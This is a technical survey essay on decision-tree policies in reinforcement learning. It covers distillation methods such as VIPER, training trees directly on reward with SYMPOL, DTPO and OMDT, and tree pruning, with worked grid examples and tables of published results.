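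*No silver bullet* argues that even readable models need computed explanations, because the explanations people find by inspection can be redundant. But even a redundant path through a deployed tree accurately records the tests that led to the action, whereas a surrogate tree's path does not record how the network chose its action.

### How VIPER copies a network

If a tree good enough to explain the network could replace it, it makes sense to try to build one. The simplest method is to fit a tree to records of the network's actions. But the tree will eventually make a small mistake that takes the agent to a state the network never visited. The tree has no data for that state, so it is likely to make another mistake. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, addresses this by letting the copy control the agent while the network supplies the correct actions. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy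 Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which adds a way of ranking mistakes by how serious they are.

1. Run some episodes and collect the states the agent visits. The network controls the agent in the first round, and the latest tree does so in every later round.
2. Feed each state to the network and note the action it would take there. Add these pairs of states and actions to the ones from earlier rounds.
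3. Give each state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V and Q are the network's values and the minimum is over all actions a. This is the return that the agent would lose by taking the worst action once and following the network from then on.
4. Draw a new training set from the collected pairs, choosing each in proportion to its weight, and fit a tree to it with CART, a standard program from 1984.
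5. Go back to the first step. After a fixed number of rounds, keep whichever tree did best in testing.

The action values for the four-cell world show how the weights work. In the top-right and bottom-left cells, the best action is worth 99 and the worst 97.03, so the weight is 1.97. In the top-left cell, the weight is 98.01 − 97.03 = 0.98. In the goal cell, every action is worth 100, so the weight is 0. If all four cells came up equally often, about 40% of the new training set would come from each of the first two cells, 20% from the top-left and none from the goal. The tree could then choose any action in the goal cell. A method that aimed at fidelity would use branches to copy the network there, with no benefit.

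When a network outputs action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q, so a state counts as critical when the network assigns some action a very low probability.

Bastani and colleagues prove that counting a copy's disagreements with the original policy can mislead if the count ignores how much reward each one loses. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. Suppose there are ten cells on either side, with the largest reward, 33, below the ninth cell to the left and a slightly smaller one, 32.5, at the far right. The best policy goes left nine times and then down. A copy that always goes left passes through 11 cells, counting the start, and disagrees with the best policy only in the cell where it should have gone down, but it earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees in every cell except the last and earns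 32.5. As the corridor grows longer, the first copy's rate of agreement along its own route approaches 100%, while the second's approaches zero.

### What the trees could do, and what Bastani and colleagues proved

For Atari Pong, the researchers trained trees to copy a network that played from images and won every point, for the maximum score of 21. VIPER matched that score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAGGER without the weights needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAGGER's had 3,459.

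The Pong tree takes as input seven numbers extracted from the game's images, including the ball's position and velocity. The network starts from pixels and may or may not calculate anything like the ball's velocity, so the tree can't be carrying out the same computation. When the tree itself plays, its paths fully explain its choices, given the seven numbers, but using them to explain how the network plays would be guesswork.

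Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a program can check them. They built a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards the bottom edge. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in test runs. The researchers then wrote the game's rules and the tree as logical formulas and used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, to look for a starting position from which the tree would lose. Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

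They repaired the tree by adding one test at the top, which moves the paddle in a safer direction in that region. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. After either change, Z3 showed that no losing start remained, provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum. Each check took under five seconds.

The original network did not lose from the position that Z3 had found, but the researchers could not tell whether it lost from others. If the tree had been a surrogate for the network, the search would have found a fault that the network didn't have, and the proof about the repaired tree would have guaranteed nothing about the network.

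Their results for balancing a pole on a cart are more modest. A tree with a single test kept the pole up for all 200 steps of an episode, but the proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The team also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole returns to upright after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network it imitated was stable, because the network had been rewarded only for keeping the pole from falling. The researchers had to train a tree to imitate a classical controller instead, with a formula at each leaf rather than a fixed action. They could then verify stability for small disturbances, using a closer approximation of the physics.

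They also measured how far the inputs to the Pong tree could shift before its action changed, which took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. They ran the same test on a neural network that took the same seven numbers as input, using Reluplex, a leading tool for networks at the time. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. These timings are from 2018 and are little evidence of how current tools perform.

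Milani and colleagues extended VIPER to teams. In one of their games, two defenders must cover two targets, only one of which is real, while an adversary tries to find out which. Trees trained separately to copy each defender's network covered both targets in 33% of episodes on average, against a range of adversaries. The researchers' algorithm, MAVIPER, grows the trees together. Before each new split, it predicts what the teammates' finished trees will do, and it discards training states in which too few of the trees would choose correctly. MAVIPER raised the rate by 44 percentage points.

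The trees suggested why. In the trees MAVIPER grew, each defender mostly tested its position relative to a different target, whereas the separately grown defenders both concentrated on the real one. This evidence comes from a measure of feature importance, which can depend on the order of tests in a tree, so it is only suggestive. But it is evidence about the policies that played the game, because the trees themselves chose the defenders' actions.

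### Small errors over a long episode

A fidelity of 99% sounds close to perfect. It is a rate per step, though, and an episode may have hundreds of steps. If the tree matches the network with probability 0.99 at each step, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a full match over 200 steps is

0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134

or about 13%. Other rates give the following results.

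| Fidelity per step | Expected disagreements in 200 steps | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 97% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because they probably cluster. Consecutive states resemble each other, so a tree that is wrong in one is likely to be wrong in the next. If all the errors at 99% fidelity fell in a tenth of the episodes, the rest would have none.

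A surrogate tree's errors don't affect what the agent does, because the network chooses the actions, but a step-by-step explanation of an episode will usually contain a mistake. When the tree is the policy, an error changes the next state and so every state after it. In the worst case, one wrong action forfeits all later reward, as when the pole falls in cart-pole. The guarantee for DAGGER then allows the total loss to grow with the square of the episode's length. Bastani and colleagues prove that with their weights the loss grows only in proportion to the length, as long as the tree is accurate in the states where mistakes greatly reduce later reward.

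In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) trained many VIPER trees to balance a pole and compared them with a method of their own. The best VIPER trees chose the same action as the network they imitated in 97% of states. If each step carried an independent 3% chance of disagreement, hardly any 200-step episode would pass without one, yet these trees earned the full reward of 200. Most of their disagreements must have been harmless, presumably because a nearly upright pole survives a push in either direction.

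### When a copy outperforms the original

An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it can only cut the state space parallel to the axes and needs a staircase of small cuts to follow a slanted boundary. MoËT ("mixture of expert trees"), by Vasic and colleagues, first divides the space with slanted cuts and then fits a separate tree in each part. In a grid where the best policy changes along a diagonal, VIPER's tree grew from 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid to 21 nodes for a 10 × 10 grid, while MoËT stayed at three.

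With this freedom, fidelity on pole balancing rose from 97% to over 99%, at the same reward. The improved copy is a single rule: push right if

2.18 × position + 7.22 × velocity + 20.64 × angle + 25.33 × angular velocity > −1

and otherwise push left. It matches the network better than a VIPER tree of depth six, and it is shorter. But it has no path to read. All four features enter into every decision, and "the weighted sum was above −1" is a poor answer to someone who wants to know which condition triggered the push. Milani and colleagues considered the method and decided that its gains over VIPER were too small to justify the more complex structure.

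On a simulated Moon landing, the best copies outscored the network they imitated. The network averaged 190.9 points, the best VIPER tree about 215, and the best of Vasic and colleagues' models over 260. The higher scores are good news for someone who intends to deploy a copy, but they are a reason to doubt that it explains how the network lands, because a copy that scores 70 points more evidently acts differently at important moments.

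The same tension appears in a recent series of surrogates for Atari games. Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER in 2025. It gives each feature of a state a Shapley value, which is the feature's share of the credit for the output, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. SILVER uses these values to sort the states into one cluster per action, looks for states on the boundary between clusters, and fits a simple model to those boundary states. The original method assumed only two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) adapted it to more than two by taking the action for each boundary state from the network.

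Their version finds one boundary state for each pair of actions, so the surrogate learns from 36 states in Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 153 in RoadRunner, which has 18. That is very little data for reconstructing a video game policy. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression surrogate, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features, reached 82.9% fidelity but played badly. In RoadRunner, a tree with only 54.7% fidelity played better than the network it copied.

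Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, dropped the boundary states and trained on everything the network had visited in 1,000 episodes. They describe the surrogates as consistent with the network because every training label comes from it. That describes the labels; how far the fitted model reproduces them is a matter for measurement. For one of the networks that learned the Moon landing, the results were these:

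| Surrogate | Fidelity | Return, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The 198.4% is less impressive than it looks, because this network was one of the weaker ones and a percentage of a low score can vary widely. Even so, which of the two surrogates ranks higher depends on the column. A few of the other matches in the study are meaningless, as the researchers acknowledge, because in both Atari games one of the three training algorithms produced a network that took the same action at every step, which any surrogate can copy.

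Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That order suits a tree that will replace the network, but it should be reversed for a surrogate, which is meant to describe a particular network, including its faults. A surrogate that earns a high return by choosing different actions from the network is a worse description of it. Fidelity is therefore necessary for a surrogate, though not sufficient.

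Their Atari trees are also limited in both uses because the features are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and none has a stated meaning. One path for Ms. Pac-Man leads to action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08.

### Do readable policies perform as well?

Rudin's remaining premise was that readable models often perform as well as black boxes, and her evidence comes from prediction. When she worked on forecasting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm. On data from a Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. She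 limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, and acknowledges that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that many interesting problems have no adequate interpretable model. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. These points may justify using a black box, but they don't show that explanations will help people understand it.

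For policies, the answer depends on the task and on what counts as readable. A tree with a single test can balance a pole for 200 steps. In Milani and colleagues' games, when one agent switched from its network to a MAVIPER tree of depth six, its team kept more than 75% of its performance in every environment. Some of the loss comes from the distillation itself, before anyone prunes the tree. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues' tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points against the network's 4,189, or 96%. Every path in that tree faithfully records how the robot chose its movement, and a program could extract a sufficient reason from any of them, but no one could learn how the robot runs by reading the whole tree.

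## Training a decision tree directly on reward

A tree that controls the agent has faithful decision paths, however it was produced. But distillation uses the tree's few tests to reproduce a network, and the tree that best imitates an expert may not be the best tree for the task.

Kohler and colleagues show this on the four-cell grid. In the goal cell, all four actions are equally good, so an expert trained by Q-learning that breaks ties by the order of the actions will most likely go left there. The expert then uses right, down and left, but a tree with one test has only two leaves. Suppose the expert goes right from both left-hand cells. The optimal tree, "if x ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go down", disagrees with the expert only in the goal cell. The tree "if x ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go left" disagrees only in the top-right cell, which the expert leaves after one step. The second tree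 has higher fidelity because the expert spends nearly all its time in the goal cell. But it moves the agent back and forth along the top row forever, and its average return is 49.75, compared with 99.0 for the optimal tree.

VIPER would give the goal cell no weight if the expert's values were exact. But VIPER found an optimal one-test tree less often when the expert broke ties by order rather than at random, presumably because the estimated values in that cell still differed between actions.

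Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found a similar problem on a larger map, a slippery 12 × 12 grid with holes. They limited VIPER's tree to seven tests. It used some of its leaves to copy the expert's actions on the right-hand side of the map, which the tree never reached, and it fell into holes on the left. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19, while a tree of the same size chosen for its return scored 0.68.

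### Why gradients fail on yes/no tests

If copying a network wastes tests, researchers could instead train the tree directly on reward, as they do with networks. But policy-gradient methods only work if a small change in one of the policy's parameters slightly changes how likely the agent is to take each action.

As the threshold in a yes/no test changes, the return stays flat except where it jumps. Consider the tree "if x ≤ c, go right; otherwise, go down". In the grid, x is either 0.5 or 1.5, so every threshold c from 0.5 up to just below 1.5 gives the optimal policy and an average return of 99.0. Any other threshold sends the agent in the same direction everywhere, for an average of 49.75. A training program that starts at c = 0.3 therefore gets no indication that it should raise c. Choosing the feature is also a problem, because there is nothing halfway between testing x and testing y.

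Standard tree-fitting programs such as CART don't use gradients, but they must be given the right action for each state, which a reward doesn't provide.

### Soft trees, hardened after training

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replace each yes/no test with a gradual one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·s − φ)))

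Here s is the list of state features, β gives each feature a weight, φ is the threshold and α sets how steep the transition is. The tree takes both branches at once, weighting "yes" by p and "no" by 1 − p, and the probability of each action is a weighted average over the leaves.

Suppose a test on the grid uses only x, with φ = 1 and α = 4, and "yes" leads to "down". At x = 0.5, p is 0.12, so the agent goes down with probability 0.12 and right with probability 0.88. Raising φ slightly makes "right" a little more likely, which gives the training program a slope to follow. Silva and colleagues recommend policy gradients for such trees. Their analysis of a small task with a single test showed that Q-learning can stall at thresholds where policy gradients would not.

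A soft tree sends every state down every branch, so it has no single decision path, and each test can combine all the features. Silva and colleagues therefore harden the tree after training. Each test keeps only the feature with the largest weight, with the threshold rescaled to match, and each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

Hardening can ruin a good policy. Suppose training ends with a steep test that sends the agent down if 0.6x + 0.5y > 0.95 and right otherwise. The weighted sum is 0.55 in the bottom-left cell and at least 1.05 in the others, so the agent goes right from the bottom-left cell and down from the rest, which is optimal. Hardening keeps only x, because 0.6 is the larger weight, and divides the threshold by 0.6. The new test, x > 1.58, is false in every cell, so the agent always goes right and its average return falls from 99.0 to 49.75.

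Hardening a soft decision tree can greatly reduce its reward. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024), soft trees scored the full 500 points on a pole-balancing task, but the hardened versions averaged 128. Vos and Verwer (2023) also tried hardened soft trees, but left them out of their analysis because the trees did no better than random play. Silva and colleagues report that their hardened trees earned up to seven times the reward of trees fitted to a batch of data, but this doesn't show how much reward the trees lost when they were hardened.

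One could avoid the loss by deploying the soft tree and using the hardened one only to explain it, but the hardened tree would then be a surrogate.

### Keeping the tree hard during training

Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion with a method called SYMPOL. Each test stores a score and a threshold for every feature. When the agent acts, the test uses the highest-scoring feature and rounds p to 0 or 1, so the agent always follows a single path through ordinary tests. To learn, the program calculates the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, gives a nonzero slope where the true slope is zero. On the grid, it could raise the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 and beyond, even though the agent's behaviour would not change until the threshold reached 0.5.

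Trees are harder to train stably than networks, because a change to the test at the root can send every state down a different path. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience between updates as training goes on. They also train a neural network to estimate the values of states. This network guides the updates but does not choose actions, so the finished tree's paths still describe the whole computation.

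Tests of the method covered five control tasks, and each average comes from 25 test episodes. The distilled trees in this table have a depth of up to eight and come from a simplified version of VIPER. Higher scores are better, so negative scores are better the closer they are to zero.

| Task | SYMPOL | Hardened soft tree | Distilled tree | Soft tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 | 500 |
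| Swinging up a two-part arm | −80 | −205 | −75 | −77 | −72 |
| Driving up a hill | 94 | −10 | 96 | −4 | 95 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −323 | −1,343 | −854 | −310 | −191 |
| Landing on the Moon | −57 | −221 | −150 | −124 | 241 |

SYMPOL's trees do about as well as the network on the first three tasks. They fall clearly short of it on the pendulum and far short on the Moon landing, though they beat the distilled trees on both. The landing scores aren't the limit of what trees can do. Vasic and colleagues' best VIPER trees averaged about 215 on what appears to be the same task, though they imitated different networks and may have been larger.

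The trees did better in small grid worlds, where the features are objects in nearby squares, which suit yes/no tests. In a world where the agent must find a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL averaged 0.95 and the network 0.76. Marton and colleagues concede that their method may not be ideal for tasks governed by physical relationships, where the right action often depends on several quantities together.

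SYMPOL fixes the tree's shape in advance. In these tests, each tree started with a depth of seven and 255 nodes, and removing the parts that could never affect the action left an average of 50.5 nodes.

### Refitting the tree after each batch

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) introduces DTPO, another way to train a tree despite its missing gradient. DTPO computes the gradient with respect to the action probabilities and fits the tree with a standard program.

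1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Let the tree control the agent for 10,000 steps, and estimate how much better or worse each action was than expected.
3. For every state visited, work out new target probabilities that favour the actions that did well.
4. Fit a new tree to these targets, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
5. Repeat from the second step, 1,500 times in all. Every ten rounds, test a version of the tree that always takes the most probable action, and return the best of these at the end.

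On the grid, the single leaf would give "right" a probability of 0.25. If going right turned out well from the bottom-left cell and badly from the top-right one, the target would rise above 0.25 in the first cell and fall below it in the second. The tree-fitting program would then search for a test that separates the two cells.

Each round builds a new tree from scratch, so the method can undo an early mistake at the root. But the new tree loses anything the old tree had learned that isn't reflected in the current batch, so the batches have to be large.

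Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, limiting each tree to 16 leaves. They also trained neural networks with DQN (a deep version of Q-learning) and PPO (a common policy-gradient method). The DQN networks also served as VIPER's experts. The results below are for six of the tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
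| Balancing a pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Swinging up a pole, then balancing it | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Crossing a dangerous 3D grid | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Crossing a slippery 12 × 12 grid | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Neither way of training trees is better overall. VIPER does well where its expert does, and both fail on the 3D grid. DTPO tends to succeed where PPO does. A tree beat both networks on four of the 17 tasks.

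The performance a tree gives up depends on its size limit. In a separate experiment, Vos and Verwer looked for the smallest trees with nearly optimal returns. Four leaves were enough to balance a pole and 16 were enough for the pendulum task, but balancing the pole after first swinging it up took 64 or 128. One of the four-leaf trees pushes the cart left if the pole is leaning and turning left, and right if it is leaning and turning right. Vos and Verwer acknowledge that a 29-node tree for the swing-up task may be too large to interpret completely.

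### Searching for the best small tree

With these methods, a researcher can't tell whether a disappointing tree is the best of its size or the result of poor training. OMDT, the exact method in Vos and Verwer's 2023 paper, can often determine which is the case, but it needs a complete description of the task, including every transition probability and reward.

OMDT treats the choice of a tree as a mixed-integer linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Yes/no unknowns record which test each node uses and which action each leaf holds. The other unknowns are frequencies f(s, a), which count how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The program maximises the sum of R(s, a) × f(s, a) under two main conditions:

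- the total frequency of a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the frequency of arriving from other states or staying put;
- f(s, a) is 0 unless the tree chooses action a in state s.

For the one-test tree on the grid, each cell has a starting probability of 0.25. Nothing leads into the two left-hand cells, so their frequencies stay at 0.25. The top-right cell also receives the agent from the top left, which makes 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.4975. The goal cell's frequency g satisfies

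g = 0.25 + 0.99 × (0.4975 + 0.25 + g),

so g = 99.0. Only this cell pays a reward, so 99.0 is also the average return, as before. The solver adjusts the tree and the frequencies together. Meanwhile, it keeps lowering an upper limit on what any tree of that size could earn. When the best tree found so far reaches the limit, the solver has proved that no better one exists.

Vos and Verwer ran OMDT for two hours on each of 13 tasks, which had between 16 and 2,424 states, and limited the trees to at most seven tests. On eight tasks, the trees came close to the best policy of any kind, and on seven of those the solver proved that no tree of the same size was better. On a version of the 3D grid, a seven-test tree performed as well as a 68-test tree that copied an optimal policy exactly.

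The solver ran out of time on the five tasks where a clear gap remained, so the trees may have been too small or the search too short. In tic-tac-toe, search time was at least part of the problem, because OMDT's tree scored 0.43 on the scale from random to optimal play, while VIPER found a tree of the same size that scored 0.80.

The method in *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina) needs only a deterministic simulator, some starting states and a finite list of thresholds, not a description of the task. It runs each possible tree in the simulator, from small to large.

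The program uses earlier runs to skip many of the trees. Suppose a tree tests whether a feature is at least 1, and the smallest value that passed the test during a run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not have changed any step of that run, so the program skips 2 and tries 3. For one starting state and trees of depth two, this cut the number of pole-balancing trees it had to run from 2.2 million to 49,000.

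The search still grows exponentially with the number of tests in the tree. With 40 possible tests and two actions, a tree shape with three tests can be filled in about a million ways, and one with six tests in about 500 billion. Demirović and colleagues searched trees with up to six tests in an average of 5 to 40 seconds on three control tasks, but warn that large trees or states with many features may be out of reach. The resulting tree is the best only for the thresholds and starting states they chose.

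### Tests as actions

Another approach keeps ordinary reinforcement learning but changes the task so that the agent's actions build the tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) adds actions that test a feature against a threshold, and records what the agent has found out about the current state as a lower and an upper bound for each feature. Each test narrows the bounds without changing the underlying state, until the agent makes an ordinary move, which changes the state and resets the bounds.

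On the grid, the agent starts in the top-left cell with x and y each bounded between 0 and 2. It tests whether x ≤ 1. This is true, so the bounds on x narrow to 0 and 1, and the agent moves right. The bounds then reset to 0 and 2. The agent repeats the test, finds that x is above 1, and moves down to the goal.

A program can recover a decision tree from the policy by checking which action the policy takes when the bounds are widest. If the action is a test, it becomes a node, and the program repeats the check for both outcomes. If the action is a move, it becomes a leaf.

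The policy must choose from the bounds alone. If it could also use the agent's true position, it would never need to run a test, and there would be no tree to recover. Topin and colleagues let a separate value estimate use the position during training, because the finished policy doesn't include that estimate.

The method applies a small penalty for each test, which favours short paths. On three small tasks, its trees earned about as much reward as VIPER's or slightly more, and were often shallower. In one task, a driver must either change lanes to avoid potholes or stay in a slower lane that has none. When the tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes, the method learned to stay in the slow lane, while VIPER still imitated an expert that changed lanes, so its tree earned little reward.

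Kohler and colleagues give the agent a reward ζ for each test instead of a penalty. Each test still uses up a step on which the agent could be earning 1 in the goal cell. With ζ = 0, these lost steps lower the one-test tree's average to 48.8, below the 49.75 for always going right. With ζ = 0.5, the one-test tree averages 73.9, while always going right still gives 49.75 and testing forever gives 50.

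### Why Q-learning rarely finds the one-test tree

Kohler and colleagues point out that this is a well-known kind of problem, a *partially observable* task, in which the agent must act on limited information about its true state. Agents in such tasks usually do better by remembering what they have seen, but a tree can't do this because it starts again from the root at every move. Finding a tree therefore means finding the best *memoryless* policy, one that depends only on the current observation.

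Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, even with full knowledge of the task. With the tests x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, the grid has nine possible sets of bounds and six actions, which already allows 6⁹, or about ten million, policies. Littman's result covers partially observable tasks in general, and those that come from trees are a special case, so the result makes a fast method for trees less likely but doesn't rule one out.

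Q-learning may never settle on the best combination of choices, because changing one choice changes the values of the others. At the root, the agent could be in any of the four cells, so the value of running a test is an average over them, weighted by how often the agent is in each. Those frequencies depend on what the policy does after the test.

To measure the effect, Kohler and colleagues set ζ to 0.5 and trained agents with many combinations of settings. Q-learning found the optimal one-test tree about 3% of the time. On the ordinary grid, it found an optimal policy about 50% of the time, which is lower than usual because the experiment included many poor settings. The success rate was also about 50% when the agent had the same tests available but could see its position, so the extra actions are not what makes the task hard. Most failed runs seem to have ended with a tree with no tests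 that always moves in the same direction.

Versions of the algorithms that use the true position during training, as Topin and colleagues' do, found the tree more often, but still not reliably. Reinforcement learning did consistently find the best tree when the task was to classify points and the agent's answer didn't affect which point came next. In that case, the agent's choices don't change how often each state comes up, which removes the underlying difficulty.

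The experiment uses a four-cell world and simple algorithms, so the 3% is not an estimate for other tasks. But a method that fails on a tree with one test is unlikely to do better on larger ones. Kohler and colleagues also repeated the pole-balancing comparison from the 2021 paper with deep networks. They found that imitation did better than training on reward, whereas Topin and colleagues had found little difference.

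They conclude that trying to overcome partial observability "seems like a bad research direction", and recommend either imitation or *parametric* trees, whose shape is fixed before training. SYMPOL, which uses a parametric tree, avoids the hidden-state problem because its policy starts from the full state and runs the tree's tests as part of its own calculation, rather than as separate steps in the environment. But someone has to choose the tree's shape. A tree that is too small can't represent a good policy, and one that is too large may need pruning before anyone can read it.

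## Pruning, tree size and human understanding

With enough patience, anyone can work through a decision tree by hand and find what it will do in a given state. Lipton calls this quality *simulatability* in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018). In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues point out that the word covers both how hard it is to reproduce the steps from a single state to an action and how hard it is to read through the entire policy. These can differ enormously for a tree, but they are about equally hard for a neural network, because nearly every weight takes part in every decision.

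A perfectly balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests, but each path has only ten, and most people could follow one path in a minute. Understanding the whole tree is harder because it contains 1,024 rules, one for each leaf. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take almost three hours, and the reader would still have to remember them well enough to notice any pattern. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between a tree's local complexity, which is at most its depth, and its global complexity, which depends mainly on the number of leaves.

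If such a tree controls a lunar lander, someone who wants to know when the lander fires its main engine might have to piece the answer together from hundreds of leaves. The tree is completely faithful to the policy, but it explains little to a person beyond individual choices.

### Distilling networks into large trees

Ringer and Tokic aimed to make trees of this size readable. They distilled ten trained networks from a public collection into trees of at most 1,024 leaves, using a method that Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The table gives the average reward per episode, with the spread after the ± sign.

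| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Balancing a pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Driving up a hill | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Driving up a hill, continuous actions | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Landing on the Moon | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| Landing on the Moon, continuous actions | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
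| Swimming (Swimmer) | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walking on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

Most of the trees earn nearly as much reward as their networks, but the running robot's tree keeps only 56% of its network's reward and the walking robot's tree 46%. The walking robot's reward also varies widely, with a spread of more than half its average. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably to blame. Bastani and colleagues' earlier tree for the same running robot gives this some support, since it kept 96% of its network's reward with 9,757 nodes, while a tree with 1,024 leaves has only 2,047 nodes. But their network scored less than half as much as the running robot's network here, so it may have been easier to copy.

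The size of a distilled tree is a poor guide to how hard the task is. The pole-balancing tree grew far larger than necessary because the settings allowed it, but the tree for driving up a hill never grew beyond 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048.

### Four ways to cut a tree

The mildest form of pruning is *subtree collapsing*, which leaves the policy unchanged. When both outcomes of a test lead to leaves with the same action, a program replaces the test and its leaves with a single leaf, then checks whether the test above can be removed too. Ringer and Tokic collapse the tree after each of the other kinds of pruning, because removing one action often produces two identical leaves side by side.

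Collapsing does not remove every redundant test. In the enlarged grid tree, each test on x has one leaf for "right" and one for "down", so nothing collapses and the useless test on y stays.

*Depth pruning* replaces each subtree below a chosen level with a leaf. Each new leaf gets the action most common among the training states that reached it.

*Impurity pruning* looks for places where the training states nearly all call for the same action. It measures this with Gini impurity, here in its form for any number of actions:

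1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is the share of the node's training states that have a particular action. If the network pushed left in 95% of the states and right in the other 5%, the impurity is 1 − 0.9025 − 0.0025 = 0.095. A program that cuts every node below 0.1 would replace this one with a leaf that always pushes left. That might be harmless, or the 5% might be the states in which the pole is about to fall. The impurity is the same either way.

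Ringer and Tokic's method, *Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning*, runs the agent to identify the parts of the tree it seldom uses, on the assumption that those parts matter less.

1. Run the tree in the task and count how often the agent's decisions pass through each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes. The batch starts at the square root of the tree's size, rounded down to a power of two, which makes 32 for a tree with 1,024 leaves.
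3. Run the smaller tree and measure its average reward. If the reward is at or above a floor, accept the cut.
4. If the reward is below the floor, split the batch in half and try each half separately, down to single nodes if necessary.
5. Collapse the tree, count the visits again and return to the second step. When no candidates remain, try the nodes that failed earlier once more, and stop when none of them can go.

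Testing nodes in batches saves time, since every measurement of reward means running the agent again.

### How small losses add up

The floor depends on the original tree's reward, R_base, and on the reward after the last accepted cut, R_last. Two settings control it. The tolerance δ limits the loss in a single step, and the stability φ is meant to limit the total loss:

- largest loss per step: Δ = δ × |R_base|
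- absolute minimum: Φ = R_base − (1 − φ) × |R_base|
- ceiling: Γ = R_base − Δ
- floor for the next cut: min( max(R_last − Δ, Φ), Γ )

The formula uses the absolute value of R_base because in some tasks all rewards are negative. Without the ceiling, the floor would rise whenever pruning happened to raise the reward, and the higher floor could block later pruning.

Suppose the original tree scores 236.5, with illustrative settings of δ = 0.1 and φ = 0.5. Then Δ is 23.65, Φ is 118.25 and Γ is 212.85. Suppose also that each cut lowers the score by almost as much as the rule allows.

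| Cut | Reward before | Floor | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236.5 | 212.85 | 213 |
| 2 | 213 | 189.35 | 190 |
| 3 | 190 | 166.35 | 167 |
| 4 | 167 | 143.35 | 144 |
| 5 | 144 | 120.35 | 121 |
| 6 | 121 | 118.25 | 119 |

Each cut loses at most a tenth of the original reward, but after six cuts the tree earns about half of that reward. The absolute minimum first takes effect at the sixth cut.

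Even that minimum is uncertain, because the step-by-step algorithm in the paper's appendix sets the floor at the *lower* of R_last − Δ and Φ. With the same settings, the first cut could then reduce the reward to 118.25. If the reward fell to 119, the next floor would be 95.35, and the floor would keep falling with further cuts. Ringer and Tokic seem to have intended the formula in the main text, since they describe Φ as the lowest acceptable reward, but anyone relying on the guarantee would need to check which version the program uses.

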